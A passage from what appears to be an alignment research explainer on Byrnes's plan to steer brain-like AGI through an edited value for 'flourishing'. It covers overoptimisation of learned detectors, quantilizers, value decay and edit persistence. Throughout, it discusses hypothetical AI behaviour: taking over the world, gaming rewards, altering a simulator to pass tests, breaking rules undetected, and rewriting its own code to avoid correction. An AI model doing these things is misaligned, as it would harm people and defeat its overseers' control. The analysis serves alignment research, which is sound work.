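The experiment also doesn't show that the model came to value truth. A language model of this kind has no separate value function that researchers could check for such a value, and more accurate writing could come from a collection of better habits. The experiment does show that a signal read from a learned representation can guide reinforcement learning without the model immediately finding a way to cheat. Prasad and colleagues think correcting mistakes was easier for the model to learn than fooling the probes, but they accept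 that more optimisation could change this.

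## What does a planner do when it maximises a learned concept detector?

The Goodfire experiment used probes to choose among at most a few hundred responses at a time. An AGI planning for human flourishing could consider far more plans and carry out the one its concept detector scored highest. A detector that is accurate about ordinary plans can still be badly wrong about the highest-scoring one.

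The AGI's concept of flourishing would be a loose bundle of associations, so Byrnes expects that no possible future would match all of them. A very powerful AGI might therefore look for the closest match. It might take over the world and stop people and society from ever changing, because change would make the match worse. Or it might wipe out humanity and run an endless, modified version of the video game The Sims, which would also match poorly, but perhaps better than anything the AGI could achieve with real people. Byrnes offers these only as random examples of what might go wrong.

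### Edge instantiation

Both examples illustrate edge instantiation, the tendency of a strong optimiser to satisfy a goal with an extreme case its designers did not have in mind. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky presents this as a hypothesis about advanced AI in *Edge instantiation*, an article last edited in 2016. He expects that for most goals people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution will look like a weird extreme to us.

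He credits part of the explanation to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extremes. Suppose an AI has to make as many smiling faces as possible from a fixed amount of material. Halving the material in each face doubles the number it can make, so the best plan uses the smallest face that still counts. The goal's wording is ambiguous about size, but the AI arrives at such a strange reading because it is maximising the number of faces.

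The smiling-faces example comes from an argument about a proposal much like Byrnes's. In 2001, Bill Hibbard suggested that simple machines could learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what the simple machines had learned as the emotional values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard replied that recognition systems would by then be more accurate than people and would not make such an obvious mistake.

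Yudkowsky argued in *Magical Categories* (2008) that accuracy on the training examples can't show whether an AI has learned the intended concept. Photographs of smiles and frowns include no molecular smiley faces, so they fit a concept that includes such faces and one that excludes them equally well. People find the second concept obvious because they know what they want the AI to do, and they don't notice that they are using this knowledge. Even with a perfect smile detector, a weak AI could produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers and would seem to work, while a powerful one could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

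Byrnes's plan partly addresses this objection. The AGI's concept of "flourishing" would draw on everything it had learned about people, including that nobody uses the word to mean tiny smiley faces. But this knowledge protects people only if it lowers the detector's score for smiley faces. Otherwise, the AGI could know that people don't want them and still make them.

### How much of the winning score is error?

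Let V be a plan's true value, X the detector's error about it, and S = V + X its score. The system considers n plans and chooses the one with the highest score. Suppose that V and X are independent, average 0 and follow the normal distribution, with standard deviations σ_V and σ_X. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that in this case reduces to:

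E[V | S = s] = s × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

This is the expected true value of a plan with score s. If value and error have equal spread, the fraction is 1/2, so on average half of a high score is error. If the error has twice the spread of the value, the fraction is 1/5.

The highest of n normally distributed scores rises slowly as n grows. It lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average for 10 plans and about 4.9 for a million. With σ_V = σ_X = 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, which gives these averages:

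| Plans considered | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Highest true value on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The detector scores the winning plan at twice its actual value, and the system usually doesn't choose the best plan on the list. But the winning plan is still much better than a typical one, and searching longer keeps improving the result. Moderate, independent errors are therefore not enough to cause edge instantiation.

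Very large errors may be more common than in a normal distribution. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme one falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x² for any x above 1. Among a million plans, we would expect one to have an error above 1,000. The plan with the largest error nearly always scores highest, because differences of four or five points in true value are small compared with such errors. Its true value is about the same as a randomly picked plan's, so nearly all of its score is error.

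Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. They studied how the average true value of plans scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average falls back to that of all plans. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

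They also tested two reward models, networks trained to predict which responses people prefer. They looked at the scores of tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and searched directly for text that would score extremely well. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, but Kwa and colleagues think errors probably do depend on true value in practice, and that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

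A high share of error is also not the same as a catastrophe. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare an outcome's value with that of the future if nobody deploys the AI and the usually far lower value of a future unrelated to human preferences. A robot that breaks a vase leaves the world slightly below the first value, while a catastrophe brings it much of the way down to the second by undoing the benefits of past human activity. On this scale, a frozen society might keep much of what people have built, but replacing humanity with a video game would destroy nearly all of it.

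### Plans outside the detector's training range

The calculation above treats errors as random across all plans. A detector can also make systematic errors about plans unlike any it was trained on. Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model trained on examples where longer answers are always better. Beyond a certain length, extra words stop improving an answer, but the model keeps giving longer answers higher scores. Similarly, if every labelled clip of flourishing showed a stable community, a detector might treat stability as part of flourishing and give its highest score to a society that could never change.

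Such errors become more important as the AGI gets better at planning, because a better planner can reach futures further from the examples. (A detector can also become unreliable because the concept itself changes as the system learns, even if the plans are familiar.)

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that designers couldn't supply enough information to rule out every bad extreme. The paper's example is a hypothetical AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. Designers could forbid this once they had thought of it, but there would be too many other loopholes to list.

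Marklund and colleagues' theorem gives a minimum amount of information that a safe goal must contain about what people want. Roughly, if it takes b bits to pick out one safe outcome, and the AI can achieve only one in L of the outcomes it might aim for, the goal needs about b × L bits. b is multiplied by L because the AI needs alternatives when its first choice is impossible. In the grid example, they suggest that b might be terabytes and L millions or billions.

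This estimate depends heavily on how well knowledge about one outcome carries over to others. The main theorem assumes that it doesn't carry over at all, and an extension allows some carryover, but only within separate groups of outcomes. But a concept such as flourishing is useful because it applies to many situations. It might also contain much more information about human preferences than the designers' labels, since the system would have formed it from a vast amount of human language. So the theorem doesn't prove that the concept would fail, though it does show how much Byrnes's plan requires of it.

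### What happens when systems search against a learned score?

Researchers make a DeepDream image by repeatedly adjusting a picture to increase activity inside an image classifier, which fills the picture with eyes, fur and fragments of animals. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes compares these images to what an AGI might produce by maximising a reward function learned from data. The comparison probably exaggerates the danger in one respect, because DeepDream can change every pixel freely, whereas a planner has to find a future that is achievable according to its world model.

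The world model contains errors too. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described an agent that learned to play a video game inside a learned model of the game. It found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from launching fireballs, but these didn't work in the real game. An AGI's search could likewise favour plans that seem to work only because of a mistake in its world model. Such mistakes are easier to correct than the detector's, because the AGI can notice when a plan doesn't produce the predicted result. If the detector wrongly classifies the result as flourishing, the AGI has no reason to think the plan failed.

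Gao and colleagues measured the effect of searching harder in language models. Measuring it with people would have required a great many judgements, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller ones to imitate its preferences. They then chose the response that a smaller model scored highest out of n, and checked its gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, following this curve:

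R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the optimised choices have moved from the original model's, α sets the initial improvement, and β sets how quickly errors offset it. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond d = α/β the result is worse than with no optimisation. The researchers chose this form using searches of up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for searches of up to 60,000.

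Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because they would let the gold score keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the reward model's training range. Larger reward models and more training data improved the gold scores. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, though with a different curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much additional training data helps. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested searches of up to 8,192 responses. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any search size. This score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Multiplying the data by 500 raises √(log M) by only 40%, and doubling it would require going from a thousand comparisons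 to a trillion. A formula based on log M fitted the smallest model almost as well, so the exact curve is less certain than the slow growth.

In Byrnes's plan, the labels have to locate a concept that already exists, which might take less data than teaching a new one. But these reward models also started from language models trained on large amounts of human text, and they still improved slowly. The gold standard was a network rather than a person, so the experiments are better evidence of how the gap grows than of how often people would dislike the results.

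Training a system against a detector that reads its own internal activity can also weaken the detector's link to what it originally measured.

### Can several assessors protect one another?

Byrnes has considered basing reward on several Thought Assessors, for example for being helpful, not deceiving anyone and not getting anyone hurt. Adding up their scores would let one very high score outweigh very low ones. Suppose plan A scores 3 on all three, while plan B scores 20 for helpfulness and −5 on the other two. Plan B wins by 10 to 9. If each assessor could contribute at most 5 points, plan B would total −5 and lose. A rule that every score must be above 0 would also exclude it. Byrnes therefore favours strongly diminishing returns, minimum thresholds or both, though he has not settled the details.

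Diminishing returns don't change which plan the AGI chooses when there is only one detector and the AGI knows what each plan will achieve, because compressing the scores doesn't change their order.

Thresholds don't remove the pressure towards extremes either. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that scores 1 if a cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. A fifth bucket adds nothing to the score, but the AI can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building copies of itself to keep refilling the cauldron. Blocking one extreme strategy often leads to a similar one. For example, if the designers forbid the AI to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it can build small helpers that build further helpers.

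Byrnes hopes that an assessor for "things that an ethical human would plausibly do" would help, because it approves a limited range of plans rather than listing forbidden ones. He doesn't think it would be enough alone.

Engineers could also average several detectors of the same concept. In the earlier calculation, averaging four detectors with independent errors raises the share of true value in a high score from 50% to 80%. However, detectors trained on the same clips and reading the same world model would share many errors. If half of each detector's error variance were shared, averaging four would raise the figure to only 62%, and adding more could not raise it above 67%. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier research in which combining reward models reduced over-optimisation. One of those studies, published by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues in 2023, found that combining them did not eliminate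 it.

Using several assessors requires engineers to find and check several concepts instead of one. Anything they leave out can still go to an extreme. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that maximises human safety and reduces human freedom to zero. If many assessors have strict thresholds, there might also be no plan that passes them all.

### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

A quantilizer, proposed by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, takes ordinary plans from a source such as a model that imitates people. It then picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of those plans, instead of choosing the highest-scoring one.

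A quantilizer that chooses from the top fraction q of a source's plans can make any particular plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the source. If one in a million of the source's plans would be disastrous, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 0.1% has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking a disastrous plan, even if the detector gives every disaster a top score.

Choosing from the top fraction of plans, rather than taking the highest-scoring one, lowers performance. If errors are normal and have the same spread as true values, a plan from the top 0.1% has an average true value of 2.4, compared with 3.4 for the highest-scoring of a million plans. The loss is greater with heavy-tailed errors, because most plans in the top fraction would be there through error. Kwa and colleagues' result for plans above a threshold applies here, so choosing from an ever smaller top fraction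 would eventually bring almost no benefit. The limit on disasters would still hold, but it would weaken as the fraction, q, shrank.

The limit also applies to each choice separately. If every choice carried the full risk of one in a thousand, an AGI that made 1,000 independent choices would have a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Engineers could instead let it choose a single long-term plan, but the source would then have to produce sensible long-term plans.

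A brain-like AGI doesn't naturally have a source of candidate plans that is independent of its values, because its values affect which thoughts come to mind as well as which plans it carries out. Yudkowsky warns that a system can end up with an extreme plan if just one stage of its thinking optimises strongly, even if the final choice doesn't. Engineers would have to ensure that the system produced its candidate plans without first searching for high scores.

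### Penalties for unfamiliar plans

Developers of language models commonly use a softer limit. They subtract a penalty from the reward when the trained model's choices differ too much from the original model's. They usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is high when the trained model often makes choices that the original model would rarely have made.

Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping training early. It didn't produce a better gold score for a given amount of change, although they warn that other training settings might give a different result.

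With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty can be too small to prevent the problem. Suppose the original model would choose a certain plan once in a billion times, and the detector wrongly scores it at a million. Raising the plan's probability to one in a thousand adds about 1,000 to the average score but only about 0.013 to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with heavy-tailed scores, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average scores with almost no penalty. In a 2025 paper, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed penalising unusual situations instead of unusual actions. That could penalise a small action with enormous consequences, but Kwa and colleagues point out that their own result still applies if the new penalty uses KL divergence.

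Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". Under certain conditions, even a goal containing very little information about human preferences can bring some benefit if the AI's optimisation is limited enough. The proof shows that a suitable goal and limit exist, but engineers would still have to find them. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such limits also reduce how much good the AI can do.

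In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes rejects penalties on unfamiliar behaviour because he thinks a useful AGI must invent and carry out unconventional strategies. He sees no other way for it to compete with or prevent out-of-control AGIs, which would not be held back by caution or human supervision. A system that refused to act whenever it was in doubt would have a similar disadvantage.

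His objection is strongest if dangerous rivals appear soon and the AGI has to deal with them. It is weaker for limited jobs, such as improving a solar panel, where an engineer could check an unusual proposal before anyone used it. Human flourishing is a broader goal, and a penalty on unfamiliar futures would count against a world without serious disease or poverty, because such a world would be very unfamiliar. The same penalty might favour keeping society exactly as it is, which is one of the outcomes Byrnes fears.

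## Does further reinforcement learning overwrite the value that was set?

A well-chosen concept helps only while the system keeps valuing it. A brain-like AGI has to keep learning after the edit, and by default that includes learning what to want. In Byrnes's 2023 plan, no reward arrives to support the high score given to flourishing, so the ordinary learning rule would lower that score a little each time the system thought about flourishing.

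### How an unrewarded value fades

In Byrnes's simplified model, a thought's value V(T) is the average of its concepts' values, v₁ to vₙ, weighted by their shares of attention, w₁ to wₙ. Temporal-difference learning calculates an error, δ, and then shifts each concept's value in proportion to its share:

δ = r + γV(T′) − V(T)

vᵢ ← vᵢ + α wᵢ δ

Here r is the reward that follows thought T, T′ is the next thought, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later value count for less. The learning rate α scales each correction.

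Suppose engineers have set the value of flourishing to 10. The system thinks only about flourishing for a moment, receives no reward and moves on to a thought worth 0. The error is −10, so with α = 0.01 the value drops by 0.1 to 9.9. Each further visit removes 1% of what remains, which leaves 10 × 0.99ⁿ after n visits. The value halves after about 69 visits and falls to 1% of its original level after about 460. If each visit lasted a third of a second, 460 visits would take about two and a half minutes.

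These numbers are illustrative, and a real system might learn far more slowly. Decay also slows when one thought about flourishing leads to another, because the second thought's score makes up for the missing reward. With two such thoughts in a row and γ = 0.99, the error after the first is only −0.1. The full correction comes when the train of thought ends without reward.

### Why protecting one number isn't enough

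Excluding flourishing from the updates would hold its value at 10. But the learning rule corrects the score of a whole thought, so it can still change the value of any other concept in the thought to make up the difference.

Suppose that whenever the system thinks about flourishing it also thinks about helping people, and that the two concepts share its attention equally. The joint thought starts with a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. No reward follows, so the value of helping falls until the error is zero, which happens at −10 because 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0.

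| Visits | Flourishing, alone and unprotected | Helping, with flourishing held at 10 | Joint thought, with flourishing held at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 69 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 4.2 |
| 460 | 0.1 | −6.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,840 | 0.0 | −9.9 | 0.05 |

An engineer who checked the value of flourishing would still find it at 10, but the system would no longer be drawn to plans that promoted flourishing. The system would also have learned a strong dislike of helping.

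The numbers in this example are also invented, and the cancellation is complete only because the two concepts always occur together. If the system thought about helping on its own just as often, again without reward, those thoughts would pull the value of helping back towards 0, to about −2, and the joint thought would keep a value of 4. A real value function would have many more concepts and probably wouldn't simply average their values. That could make cancellation easier, because a more flexible function could learn that flourishing is worth nothing in one context, such as making plans.

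### Freezes, floors and caps

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes considers stopping all desire updates while the system keeps learning about the world. This would prevent both decay and cancellation. However, the system could no longer store the results of its planning as habits, and any bad values from earlier training would remain. Anything it learned about after the updates stopped would have no value of its own, however much it mattered to people.

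Byrnes thinks it is more realistic to let updates continue within limits. Engineers would set a minimum for the value of flourishing, so that it could never fade, and a cap on every other value, so that nothing could rival it. The cap has to apply to dislikes as well, or a dislike of other concepts could still outweigh the value placed on flourishing.

Suppose all other values must stay between −3 and 3. The joint thought about flourishing and helping can't score below 3.5. But a complicated plan contains many concepts, so flourishing might get only a fifth of the attention. If everything else in the plan has fallen to −3, the plan scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−3) = −0.4, which makes it unattractive. A plan is sure to score above zero only if flourishing gets more than about 23% of the attention. Tighter limits lower that threshold but leave less room for useful habits. Byrnes expects weak habits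 to be enough for a very capable AGI.

Engineers could instead make the reward agree with the edit. If the reward function issues 10 whenever the system thinks only about flourishing, the error is zero and the value lasts. This is close to Byrnes's 2022 version, so it brings back the problems of daydreaming and of plans that exploit the concept detector's errors.

### Reactions that confirm themselves

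Some human reactions resist correction even though nothing outside the person supports them. In 2021 the writer Scott Alexander called these "trapped priors". Byrnes explains them by "defer-to-predictor mode". A Thought Assessor learns to predict a bodily reaction, such as the arousal that comes with fear, but its prediction can also set off that reaction. When someone who is afraid of spiders thinks of a harmless garden spider, the assessor predicts arousal and the prediction produces it, so there is no prediction error to correct the assessor.

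In the update rule, this amounts to checking the system's own score against itself, so the error is always zero. Byrnes notes that such a fear can survive thousands of repetitions and may need carefully designed exposure therapy.

Engineers could copy this arrangement to preserve the value assigned to flourishing without outside reward. But it would preserve a mistake equally well. If they had chosen the concept of someone saying "human flourishing", no amount of experience would lower the value assigned to that concept.

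### Means that become ends

A floor protects the value of flourishing from decay, but the steps that lead to flourishing also gain value. If recharging the battery always leads directly to a thought of flourishing worth 10, the value of recharging settles at γ × 10, which is 9 with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The step before recharging settles at 8.1, and a step ten stages before flourishing at about 3.5.

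A means can even become more valuable to the system than its end if the end is losing value. Suppose the value of recharging has settled at 9 when the value of flourishing starts to decay from 10. The system thinks of the two in turn, and α is still 0.01. Recharging gets its value from flourishing, so its value falls later. The two values are equal after 11 rounds. After 69 rounds, flourishing has fallen to 5 while recharging is still at about 7.6. The system would prefer recharging to flourishing for a long time before both values got close to zero.

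Even if the value of flourishing can't fall below 10 and the value of a means can't rise above 3, the system could still sometimes choose the means over a plan that promotes flourishing. Gathering resources could score 3 if the system thought about nothing else, while a plan to open a clinic would score only 2 if flourishing got a fifth of the attention and the rest of the plan was neutral. Ordinary learning would lower the value of gathering resources once it stopped being useful, but freezing that value would prevent this correction.

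In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes hopes that the AGI's good feelings about human flourishing "will not be crushed entirely" when it reflects on what to do with its life. He doesn't require them to outweigh everything else it values. This is a low standard for a powerful system, because an AGI could retain some concern for people and still harm them when they got in the way of something it valued more.

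### Over-sculpting and under-sculpting

Byrnes came to see how much further learning to allow as a general problem in alignment. He describes each desire update as sculpting the system's desires to match the reward function more closely. After enough updates, the system wants whatever that function scores highly, including outcomes that exploit its loopholes. This specification gaming is the danger of over-sculpting. For example, if the reward depends on human approval, an AGI might kidnap people's families to force them to approve.

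Under-sculpting means stopping or limiting the updates, so that old values remain while the system's beliefs change. The main danger is that the valued concept comes to mean something else while the value attached to it stays the same. Byrnes places his 2023 plan at the extreme under-sculpting end of the range. One advantage of over-sculpting is that engineers can at least read the reward function and ask what would score well.

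Byrnes is sceptical that engineers could let the updates run for a while and then stop them, because he expects a system to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. If the bad motive comes first, it will already be there whenever they stop. Machine-learning engineers use a similar method, early stopping, when a network tends to learn the real pattern in its data before the accidental details. Wentworth suggested in 2020 that human values might likewise be simpler to learn than the details of how people collected the training data.

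Byrnes looked instead for ways to block some updates and allow others, and in 2025 he thought human compassion might work like this. He imagines an all-powerful being, Omega, who offers him a series of secret bargains. The first would put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and spare 100,000 people from HIV. By the tenth day, the bargain would destroy a planet of peaceful aliens and get Byrnes's spouse a bubble tea. Byrnes would accept the first bargain and refuse the last, though nobody would ever find out. An AGI that gets reward only for visible behaviour would learn from a similar series of temptations that it benefits from breaking rules undetected.

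His explanation was that the brain learns to recognise other people when they are physically present and stops updating that recognition when they are absent. The learned response still operates, so thinking about suffering aliens is unpleasant, but people don't learn to stop caring just because the aliens aren't there.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he corrected the emphasis. He now thinks that blocking updates doesn't make anyone kind, and by itself leads to things like phobias and aversion to risk. The important part of the example is that the reward depends on whether he believes the aliens are happy. This weakens the case for the 2023 plan, because human compassion is no longer an example of limited updating producing good motives. Compassion seems to need a reward aimed at the right thing, which the 2023 plan doesn't provide.

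### The 2026 dilemmas

The same essay, from July 2026, describes two related dilemmas. One concerns learned reactions, such as finding something good or dishonest. If the system keeps learning these reactions from new labels or rewards, it will eventually meet situations, such as ones created by new technology, where the labels no longer match what its designers intended. If it stops learning them, the old reactions will gradually lose their original meaning as the world and the system's understanding of it change.

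The other dilemma concerns values such as the belief that torture is bad. If designers don't fix these values, they can't predict what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and knowledge. If they do fix them, they rule out moral progress, and the system may break down when its ideas change.

Byrnes found all of these options unacceptable. He would reject one plan because it continued the updates and the next because it stopped them, until he began to suspect that no good solution existed. He now thinks that reasoning was a mistake, because human societies face both dilemmas too and would even if AGI were impossible.

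Where a choice is necessary, he mostly leans towards continuing the updates and leaving values open, as people do. The 2023 plan relies mainly on the opposite approach, which is to trust the AGI to look ahead and preserve the values it cares about. He also hopes to postpone some of the difficulty by having the AGI help people work out how to handle advanced AI before it deploys radical new technology. But he warns that thinking hard about philosophy could transform the AGI's ideas even if the outside world stayed the same.

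### Can a system guard its own values?

People protect their values in a small way by avoiding experiences that might change them. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", since exploration in reinforcement learning means trying new actions and situations. An AGI could also use more direct methods, such as lowering its own learning rate, building a successor with different learning code, or inspecting each update to its desires and undoing the ones it disliked.

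An AGI could avoid experiences that would create a new temptation, but it couldn't avoid the decay described above in the same way. Its desire for flourishing weakens whenever it thinks about flourishing without reward, and it can't avoid such thoughts while working towards that goal. It would have to alter its own learning before the desire faded. At a learning rate of 0.01, half of the desire would be gone after 69 such thoughts. Developers would have good reasons to stop an AGI from rewriting its own code, and their safeguards would also block this kind of self-protection.

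A system's ability to protect its values is useful only if those values are good. Some alignment researchers have hoped for a system that acquires good values early and then becomes clever enough to keep them. In 2022, Alex Turner described such a case in a proposal for training an AI that wants to make diamonds. But if reward is attached to a badly chosen concept, the system could use the same abilities to avoid correction.

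The values such a system keeps also depend on what it happens to want when it first becomes able to protect them. Byrnes calls this path dependence. The outcome could vary with the order of its experiences or even the random numbers used to start its training. He considers this a minor problem compared with changes in what the concept means. Path dependence matters more if he relies on the AGI's foresight, because the AGI would then decide which values to preserve.

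### Do edits to language models last?

Nobody has edited the value function of a brain-like AGI and then continued to train it. In the closest experiments, researchers edit facts in language models and then train the models further for a particular purpose (fine-tuning).

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, changed facts in GPT-2 XL, an older model. After they edited it to say that Apple had developed Windows Mobile 6.5, for example, the model gave "Apple" a probability of 0.992. They then trained it on ordinary web text, after removing passages that contained the main words of the question or the correct answer. The probability of "Apple" fell to 0.297 after 0.4 passes through this text and to 0.049 after 1.2 passes. The model came to prefer "Intel" rather than returning to the correct answer, "Microsoft".

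Facts that the model had learned in its original training lasted much better than edited ones. Editing reduced the share it answered correctly from 100% to about 80%, but fine-tuning hardly lowered it any further. This was despite the model having given the right answer a probability of only around 0.6 for these facts, compared with over 0.99 for edited ones. Wen and Zhang suggest that original facts are more durable because the model learned them from many different sentences and stored them across many layers. If values work the same way, making a desire extremely strong would not necessarily make it last.

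Fine-tuning only the layers after the fortieth, far from the edit, preserved the edited facts as well as the original ones. Wen and Zhang point out that this restricts what the model can learn and makes training less efficient. The method would also stop working if engineers made so many edits that they needed to protect every layer.

*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) found that freezing the edited layers could fail to preserve the edits. The study tested 254 combinations of models, data, editing methods and training methods. Fine-tuning weakened most edits, but by very different amounts. In one case, the success rate for 1,000 edits to Llama 2 fell from 93% to 50%, while in a few others it barely changed or rose.

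In another test on Llama 2, Cheng and colleagues changed 100 facts and then trained only the layers they had not edited. Even so, the success rate of the edits fell from 96% to 72%. This resembles the cancellation example, in which changes elsewhere make a protected value ineffective. They say that training all the layers did less damage, leaving 98% of the edits working. But elsewhere they report between 48% and 66% for the same model, editing method and type of fact, so that comparison is doubtful. Freezing may have worked better for Wen and Zhang because their freezing tests changed one fact at a time in a single layer, whereas Cheng and colleagues spread their edits over several layers.

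Experiments on a model's behaviour are more relevant to the plan than experiments on its factual knowledge, because the plan concerns desires. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from the original training is far more durable.

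It may therefore matter when a model learns a value. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) added short first-person reflections expressing chosen values to about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. Some models were trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and others only near the end, and all then had the same fine-tuning. The models trained on them from the start followed the chosen principles better and made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Late exposure did not improve those choices, but it was enough to make models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers.

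In the dilemmas, the advantage of early exposure grew from about 4 to 19 percentage points in a larger model with more training. But even values instilled early needed suitable fine-tuning, and the benefits shrank when the fine-tuning didn't match the character that the reflections had established. Byrnes's edit would come late, after the system had formed its concepts.

Values learned through reward can also withstand some later training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data to reward traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They then trained the model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. It kept more of its good behaviour than a comparison model that had received the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. However,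 they rewarded the traits in many realistic situations, which is very different from changing one score. They say more work is needed to find out what caused the resistance.

Bad tendencies can persist too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. When researchers retrained it on correct health information, activity in an internal feature linked to a "toxic persona" fell but stayed above its original level. Some effects of a bad edit to an AGI might likewise remain after engineers tried to reverse it.

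We can't infer from these results how long an edited desire would last in a brain-like AGI. Language models have no separate value function, and the later training in these experiments mostly taught them to imitate text, whereas the AGI would be correcting its values against reward. Programmers could also write a floor directly into the AGI's value function, which they can't do for a value spread through a language model. The finding most likely to apply to the AGI is that unrelated learning can undo an edit, even when the edited part stays fixed. A floor preserves a number attached to certain units in the network, but further learning could change what those units represent.

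## Can the concept be found again after the network has changed?

As an AGI keeps learning, the units that are active when it thinks about human flourishing might change, even if its understanding of flourishing stays the same. The value that engineers had set would still be attached to the old pattern of activity. To keep the plan working, they would need to find the concept again in the changed network (re-identification).

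### How a moving code weakens a fixed detector

A linear concept detector responds only to activity along one direction. If learning turns the concept's direction by an angle θ, the detector receives:

new signal = old signal × cos θ

In a network with two units, the concept of flourishing might at first produce the activity (1, 0), which a detector with weights (1, 0) scores as 1. If the network changes so that this activity rotates by 60 degrees, it becomes (0.5, 0.87). The concept is as active as before, but the detector has no weight on the second unit, so the score falls to 0.5. At 90 degrees, the activity is (0, 1) and the score is 0.

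If the value function reads the concept through the same fixed weights, the concept's value shrinks in proportion. The last column below shows how often the detector would score a thought with the concept higher than one without it. The calculation assumes that both groups of scores are normally distributed with equal spread and that their averages start three standard deviations apart.

| Turn | Signal | Value, starting at 10 | Correct rankings |
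|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 10 | 98% |
| 30° | 87% | 8.7 | 97% |
| 60° | 50% | 5 | 86% |
| 90° | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 120° | −50% | −5 | 14% |

If the code for flourishing turned by more than 90 degrees, flourishing would become unattractive. This is unlikely to happen by chance, because two random directions in a network with thousands of units are nearly always close to perpendicular. A code that drifted at random would therefore tend to lose its signal without reversing it. But the old direction could come to represent something else, which would then acquire the value attached to flourishing.

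Most experiments report only how well a detector ranks examples. A 30-degree rotation hardly affects the ranking, but it reduces the detector's output by 13%.

### Do codes move in brains?

Neuroscientists call it "representational drift" when the cells that respond to something gradually change but the animal's behaviour stays the same. In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex* (2017), Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues followed neurons in five mice for up to a month. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze in which white walls meant turn left and black walls meant turn right. They needed the recorded area for this task, since suppressing activity there in other mice reduced correct choices from about 85% to just above chance.

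The mice performed almost perfectly throughout, but only about 2% of the neurons that distinguished the two kinds of trial did so every day. After about 20 days, most neurons whose activity had matched the mouse's behaviour had lost or changed that relationship. Neurons mostly gained or lost a preference for one kind of trial, and fewer than 5% switched from one kind to the other. A fixed decoder therefore got worse over time but stayed above chance.

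The researchers also taught two of the mice new wall patterns. This made activity change faster within a session but not from one day to the next, so learning something new doesn't necessarily speed up drift.

Neural responses to smells changed more completely. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, recorded from six mice over 32 days. The pattern of activity produced by a given odour rotated by an average of 1.3 degrees a day, and the curve they fitted to the angles levelled off at 89.4 degrees. A classifier that used activity from the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff identified 74% of odours correctly on the day they trained it and 33% after 32 days, compared with 25% for guessing.

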